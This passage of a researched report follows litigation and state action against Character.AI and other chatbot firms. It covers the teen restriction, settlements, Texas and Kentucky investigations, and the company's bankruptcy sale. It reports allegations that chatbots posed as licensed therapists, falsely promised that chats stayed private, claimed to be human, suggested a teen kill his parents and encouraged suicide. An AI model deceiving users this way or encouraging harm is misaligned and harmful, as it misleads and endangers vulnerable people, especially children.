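On 29 October 2025, about a week after J.F.'s claims returned to court, Character Technologies announced that users under eighteen would lose open-ended chat with its Characters by 25 November. Until then, the company would limit their chats to two hours a day and lower the limit as the date approached. It also introduced an age-checking system (Nolan, 2025, *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*). Teenagers could still use Characters to make videos, stories and streams. The change affected about 10 percent of the app's 20 million users, according to SiliconANGLE (2025).

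The company attributed the decision to news reports, questions from regulators, and feedback from regulators, safety experts and parents. It did not mention the lawsuits or name any regulator in the explanation that SiliconANGLE quoted. Nolan pointed to both the lawsuits and a Federal Trade Commission inquiry into seven chatbot companies.

The company may have left the lawsuits out for legal reasons, since saying it had changed the app because of them could have looked like an admission while the families were still suing. Its chief executive, Karandeep Anand, played down outside pressure, saying the company would eventually have made the change anyway, according to The Star's *Character.AI to ban children under 18 from talking to its chatbots* (2025). He also said nobody yet knew whether long, open-ended chats were good or bad.

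In the announcement, the company said that regulators had asked how open-ended chat might affect teenagers "even when content controls work perfectly". This concern is close to the families' argument that the danger lay in the app's design and that filtering out bad replies would not remove it.

The change gave the families only part of the shutdown they had asked for, since adults could still use the app as before. Meetali Jain, one of their lawyers, called the decision a "good first step" but told Nolan that the company had not explained how it would verify ages or protect privacy while doing so. She also worried about teenagers who had become emotionally dependent on Characters and would suddenly lose them.

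### The settlement

The defendants agreed in January 2026 to settle five lawsuits, including the Texas suit and Megan Garcia's. Families had filed the three newer suits, two in Colorado and one in New York, on 15 September 2025, the day before A.F. testified, according to Law360's *E.S. et al v. Character Technologies, Inc. et al*. A.F. and A.R.'s case was the only Texas suit among the five, though other Texas families may have sued separately.

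The families and the companies had reached an agreement in principle, settling the main points but not yet completing the deal. MLex's *Google, Character.AI settle wrongful death lawsuits filed by parents* (2026) based its report on requests to pause the cases while they did so. The Associated Press (2026) reported that the court documents did not disclose the terms and that judges still had to approve the settlements. It is therefore unclear whether the families received money, how much, or whether the companies agreed to any of the complaint's proposed measures for the children's data.

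Duffy's *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* initially reported that Character.AI and Matthew Bergman, whose firm represented the plaintiffs in all five cases, had declined to comment. Nearly a week later, Bergman's firm and Character Technologies issued a joint statement, which Duffy quoted in an updated version of the story. It said the families would continue to raise awareness of AI safety and praised the company for taking "innovative and decisive steps" to protect teenagers. Thirteen months earlier, the same firm had called Character.AI a "defective and deadly product". The under-18 restriction may explain some of the change in tone, but joint statements are also a common part of settlements.

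No court ruled on the merits of the Texas families' claims. Payne's orders and the arbitrator's reported finding concerned whether the claims belonged in arbitration. No Texas judge decided whether Character.AI is a product under Texas law, a question Judge Anne Conway had decided for parts of the app under Florida law.

It is also unclear whether the Texas case has formally ended. In Florida, the court dismissed Garcia's suit after the agreement and gave the parties 90 days to complete the settlement or reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). No similar order has been found in the Texas case. Law360's page on the case lists no coverage after the January settlement, and Tech Justice Law's *A.F., on behalf of J.F. v. Character Technologies*, a page kept by the families' lawyers, gives no outcome.

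## The Attorney General's investigations and the state lawsuits that followed

Texas Attorney General Ken Paxton announced the first investigation on 12 December 2024. He said he was examining fifteen companies' privacy and safety practices for minors under the SCOPE Act and the TDPSA, but named only Character.AI, Reddit, Instagram and Discord.

Paxton's office described the two laws as rules on data, consent and parental control. He spoke generally of protecting children "from exploitation and harm", but the office did not mention self-harm, sexual content or violence, the main subjects of the families' complaint. A federal court had already blocked the SCOPE Act's duty to filter harmful material, so the act gave him little power over what a chatbot wrote.

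The office also claimed that the protections of both laws "extend to how minors interact with AI products". This is easy to accept for the TDPSA, which governs personal data regardless of which product collects it, but more doubtful for the SCOPE Act, which may not cover Character.AI at all. The office gave no argument for extending the SCOPE Act's protections to AI products.

Character Technologies told the technology news site Futurism that it was reviewing the announcement and welcomed working with regulators. It added that it had recently announced some of the features Paxton's office had mentioned, including parental controls.

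### Whether the lawsuit prompted the investigation

Reporters immediately connected the investigation to the lawsuit. Futurism wrote that the investigation came "just days after" the families sued. Smalley's *Texas AG launches investigation into 15 tech companies*, published by the cybersecurity news site The Record, referred to Character.AI, without naming it, as the company behind a chatbot that "suggested a teen kill his parents".

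The Center for Humane Technology (2024) came closest to calling the investigation a response to the lawsuit. Its policy director, Camille Carlton, praised Paxton for "responding quickly to these emerging harms" and said the litigation filed that week underscored the risks to children in Texas. But Carlton did not claim to know why Paxton had acted, and the Center, an expert consultant on the families' case, had an interest in presenting the state as an ally.

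Paxton's office does not appear to have said that the lawsuit played any part. In the announcement, it presented the investigations as following its October 2024 suit against TikTok for allegedly violating the SCOPE Act, and listed other privacy cases, including one against General Motors over drivers' data and a $1.4 billion settlement with Meta over facial recognition. In *Texas Attorney General Launches Investigation into 15 Tech Companies*, the law firm Hunton also described the investigations as part of a privacy initiative, which had already led the office to investigate carmakers that June.

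The office had probably been preparing something before the families sued, since it could hardly have chosen fifteen companies and worked out the grounds for investigating them in three days. The lawsuit might still have led it to add Character.AI or to announce the investigations sooner. The sentence about AI products would have been odd in an announcement about social media alone, and the office listed Character.AI first although Instagram and Reddit are much better known.

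Megan Garcia's Florida suit, filed seven weeks earlier, could explain the same details. In *ATTORNEY GENERAL RAOUL SEEKS CONSUMER PROTECTIONS IN CHARACTER.AI BANKRUPTCY* (2026), the Illinois Attorney General's office said that several states, including Illinois, began investigating the company after a 2024 wrongful death lawsuit, a description that fits Garcia's case. If her suit prompted the Illinois investigation, it could have prompted the Texas one too.

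The dates also show the state was not simply taking over the families' case. A.F. found J.F.'s chats in November 2023, about eight months before the TDPSA took effect and ten months before the SCOPE Act did. Neither law could therefore have made it illegal for a Character to send him the message about children who kill their parents. The TDPSA might have applied to what the company did with his data after July 2024, if it still held his chats.

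B.R. used Character.AI while both laws were in effect, though her overlap with the SCOPE Act was brief. By the company's account, she signed up thirteen days before that act took effect, and her mother found out in October. She had probably given a false age, in which case the act's main duties would not have applied to her.

The Texas Deceptive Trade Practices Act (DTPA) was in force throughout and could have covered claims the chatbots made to either child. Paxton did not cite it in December 2024, but his second investigation relied on consumer protection law.

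### Chatbots presented as therapists

On 18 August 2025 Paxton opened an investigation into AI chatbot platforms including Character.AI and Meta AI Studio, Meta's tool for building custom chatbots. In *Attorney General Ken Paxton Investigates Meta and Character.AI for Misleading Children* (2025), his office said the platforms might have engaged in deceptive trade practices by marketing themselves as mental health tools. It said chatbots had impersonated licensed professionals, made up qualifications and claimed to offer private counselling.

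The office also said that chatbots promised to keep conversations private while the companies' terms of service allowed the companies to record what users wrote and use it for targeted advertising and to develop their algorithms. *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* (Jones, 2026) quotes a Character.AI chatbot that posed as a therapist in a test by two consumer groups and promised, "Anything you share here stays just between you and me." A false promise like this is easier to prove than a psychological injury, because the state can compare the chatbot's words with the company's terms.

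Paxton sent the companies civil investigative demands, which an attorney general can use to compel documents or answers before suing. Those sent to Character.AI could have covered some of the records the families lacked, such as those showing how the company tested its therapist Characters and what it did with users' chats. His office has not published the demands or any replies.

Both companies pointed to their disclaimers, according to JURIST's *Texas launches inquiry into deceptive advertising and privacy risks*. Character.AI said that its Characters were fictional, that it labelled them as entertainment, and that it warned users not to rely on those with names such as "psychologist" for professional advice. Meta said that it identified its chatbots as AI and designed them to encourage users to seek qualified help when needed. A disclaimer helps less if the chatbot contradicts it, as the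 families alleged Characters did by claiming to be human. Neither reply, as JURIST reports them, addressed the promises of confidentiality.

The August 2025 investigation overlapped with the families' lawsuit more than the first one had, because their DTPA count also concerned therapist Characters. But their complaint was already eight months old and did not involve Meta. Garcia had made a similar allegation, which a Florida judge had allowed to proceed in May.

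That month Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into Meta after revelations that its internal policies had permitted chatbots to have romantic or sensual conversations with children, as JURIST noted. Meta disavowed the policies. This more recent scandal probably explains the timing of Paxton's announcement better than the families' suit does, but it doesn't explain why he chose therapy as the subject, since the policies concerned romance. The lawsuits may have influenced that choice, although Paxton's office cited none of them.

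The office said the new investigation followed "an existing investigation" into Character.AI for possible SCOPE Act violations. The first investigation was therefore still open after eight months, and Paxton had announced no findings from it.

### Kentucky sues Character.AI

Kentucky became the first state to sue over harm from a chatbot, more than a year after Texas announced its investigation. Kentucky's attorney general, Russell Coleman, sued Character Technologies on 8 January 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids’ Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026). The day before, Law360 had reported that the company and Google had agreed to settle the families' lawsuits. A settlement with a family doesn't normally stop a state from bringing its own claims.

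The Kentucky Attorney General (2026) also named Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas as defendants. Coleman alleged that the company had marketed a dangerous product as harmless entertainment. He sued in state court, which spared Kentucky some of the problems the Texas families had faced. The state had signed no arbitration agreement, and it could base its case on deception and unfair practices under consumer protection law.

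The facts he alleged closely resemble those in the private suits. According to Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026), an analysis by two lawyers at O'Melveny, the state alleged that Character.AI's age checks and filters were easy to bypass and that its human-like design made children trust it. The complaint describes the suicides of two users aged thirteen and fourteen, and a child who mentioned suicidal intentions about fifty times without the company notifying her parents or connecting her with help. Kentucky asked for a permanent injunction, civil penalties and disgorgement, which would make the company give up profits from the alleged violations.

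The two lawyers argued that other states could adapt Kentucky's theories to their own laws. Texas could easily have done so, since the DTPA covers deceptive practices and Paxton was already investigating the company under consumer protection law. On 1 May 2026, Pennsylvania's medical board brought an action alleging that a Character had presented itself as a licensed doctor, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026), a report on the states' filing in the company's bankruptcy.

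Bot Mutiny also reports, citing Kentucky's complaint, that users had created more than 21.6 million American accounts by March 2025, and that over 2.1 million of them had a declared age under eighteen. If the Texas SCOPE Act covers Character.AI, and even a small share of those 2.1 million accounts belonged to Texans who signed up after September 2024, the act required the company to protect many known minors.

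### Texas sues Discord and OpenAI

When Paxton announced the Character.AI inquiry, he also announced an investigation of Discord, a messaging service popular with video game players. That investigation led to a lawsuit, filed on 22 May 2026, in which he accused Discord of exposing children to predators and deceiving users about its safety. The Texas Tribune traced the case to the 2024 investigations, which had focused broadly on data privacy. In October 2025, after the killing of the conservative commentator Charlie Kirk, Paxton had widened the Discord inquiry to include sexual exploitation and extremist content.

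Texas sued Discord under the SCOPE Act and the DTPA. According to Crowell & Moring's *Texas Targets Big Tech With Wave of Suits and Investigations* (2026), the state asked the court to make Discord verify users' ages, give new accounts the most protective safety settings by default, hand over revenue from the alleged violations, and pay up to $10,000 for each DTPA violation. Discord replied that about 80 percent of its users were adults and that the lawsuit did not reflect the platform it had built.

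The Texas Tribune reported that Paxton cited a private lawsuit in the Discord case. In that lawsuit, the family of a thirteen-year-old girl alleged that someone groomed her on the gaming platform Roblox and later on Discord before sexually assaulting her. Paxton's use of a family's allegations to support the state's case makes his office's silence about A.F. and A.R. more noticeable, but a press release about a new investigation doesn't have to set out supporting facts as a lawsuit does.

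Paxton sued OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 23 October 2026. Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims* describes a consumer protection case alleging that ChatGPT often gives harmful advice and is addictive to children. According to Klibanoff's *Ken Paxton sues ChatGPT-maker OpenAI* (2026), Paxton's office said the chatbot had helped mass shooters and encouraged vulnerable people to die by suicide. The office also called ChatGPT "a tool that fakes human compassion" to collect children's data without parental oversight. The Texas families had made much the same argument about Character.AI.

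The state asked for an injunction requiring OpenAI to block minors from ChatGPT and to get a court-appointed evaluator's approval for new models. It also sought $10,000 per violation, according to WBAP's *Paxton Sues OpenAI And Sam Altman Over Suicide Claims* (2026). The ban on minors would go further than the restriction Character.AI voluntarily adopted in November 2025, which left teenagers some features. OpenAI did not immediately respond to Klibanoff's request for comment.

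Before Texas sued, Florida's attorney general announced a similar suit against the same two defendants on 1 June, alleging that OpenAI concealed serious risks and marketed ChatGPT to children (*Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, 2026).

### The Senate campaign

Paxton brought both cases while running for the U.S. Senate. He sued Discord four days before a Republican runoff against the incumbent, John Cornyn, and OpenAI less than two weeks before the general election. The Texas Tribune called the Discord case part of a "flurry of lawsuits" ahead of the runoff. In the same month Paxton also sued Netflix, sued Meta and WhatsApp, and opened an investigation into Meta's smart glasses, according to Crowell & Moring.

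The OpenAI suit raised the more specific concern that Paxton may have shown favouritism in choosing whom to sue. Klibanoff pointed out that Elon Musk, who was financing Paxton's campaign, owned a rival chatbot, Grok. Critics had attacked Grok for letting users make pornographic deepfakes, including of children. California was investigating, but Texas had taken no action against Musk. These facts don't show that the claims against OpenAI were weak or that Musk influenced the decision to sue.

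Paxton's office presented the lawsuits as protecting Texans from companies that knew their products were dangerous. In the OpenAI case, it blamed the company's "insatiable quest to win the AI arms race". When he sued Discord, Paxton said every parent in Texas deserved to know that their child was protected.

The office's record supports that account to some extent. It began its privacy initiative in June 2024 and sued TikTok that October, months before Paxton announced his Senate campaign in April 2025. Other attorneys general, including Democrats, brought similar cases against technology companies, so Paxton's choice of targets was not unusual. The campaign may have affected when he filed and how he publicised the cases, but it can't explain why he investigated Character.AI in December 2024. The campaign also makes it harder to explain why he did not sue Character.AI, since a company already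 associated with the deaths of children would have been an obvious target for a politician seeking attention.

### What became of the Character.AI inquiry

Texas had not sued Character Technologies by 14 October 2026. On that date, a coalition of attorneys general told a Delaware bankruptcy court that Kentucky was the only state that had sued the company, Bot Mutiny reported. Paxton's office has not announced a settlement with the company or the end of either investigation. Klibanoff's October list of firms that Texas had sued or settled with over the previous year omits Character.AI, but it also omits Discord, so the omission is weak evidence that Texas had neither sued nor settled with the company.

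Several things could explain why the inquiry produced no public result. The company may have satisfied the office privately by curing any violations, as the TDPSA allows. Its November 2025 restriction on minors also already did part of what Texas might have asked a court to order. The SCOPE Act was an uncertain basis for a case, though that would not have ruled out a DTPA claim about therapist Characters.

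Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, blaming high costs and possible liability from litigation. The filing made a lawsuit less attractive because bankruptcy can make a money penalty difficult to collect, although it does not generally prevent a state from enforcing its consumer laws.

Other states tried to influence the sale of the company. They had been negotiating with it over its handling of data, children's exposure to harmful content and chatbots that posed as professionals, but had not reached an agreement before it filed. They asked that any buyer verify users' ages with more than a self-reported birthdate and remove Characters claiming to be therapists or doctors, and that users be able to delete their data before the sale. They also warned that a new owner could reverse the company's voluntary restriction on minors.

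On 20 November the coalition asked the judge to exclude sensitive data, and models trained on that data, from the sale. According to Jones, the coalition cited cases in which the Federal Trade Commission had made companies destroy models built with improperly obtained data. The Texas families had asked for the same kind of measure, called algorithmic disgorgement, nearly two years earlier. A privacy ombudsman is also reviewing the sale for the court.

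Giella's *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* names 41 states in the coalition, and Texas isn't among them. Paxton's office had been investigating the company's treatment of children's data for almost two years, but it has not publicly explained its absence. It may have raised its concerns separately.

The company announced the results of its auction on 2 December in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). Smirks and Pangs Acquisition won the app, its brand and its AI models with a bid worth more than $32 million. Disney won a non-exclusive licence to some of the technology, along with certain of the company's legal claims, for $20 million. The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) reported that the app deal included 21 million user accounts and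 still faced a court hearing in December.

Paxton ran for the Senate instead of seeking re-election, and his term ends in January 2027, so a new attorney general will decide whether to continue the two investigations. By then, the app may belong to a company not named in either investigation.
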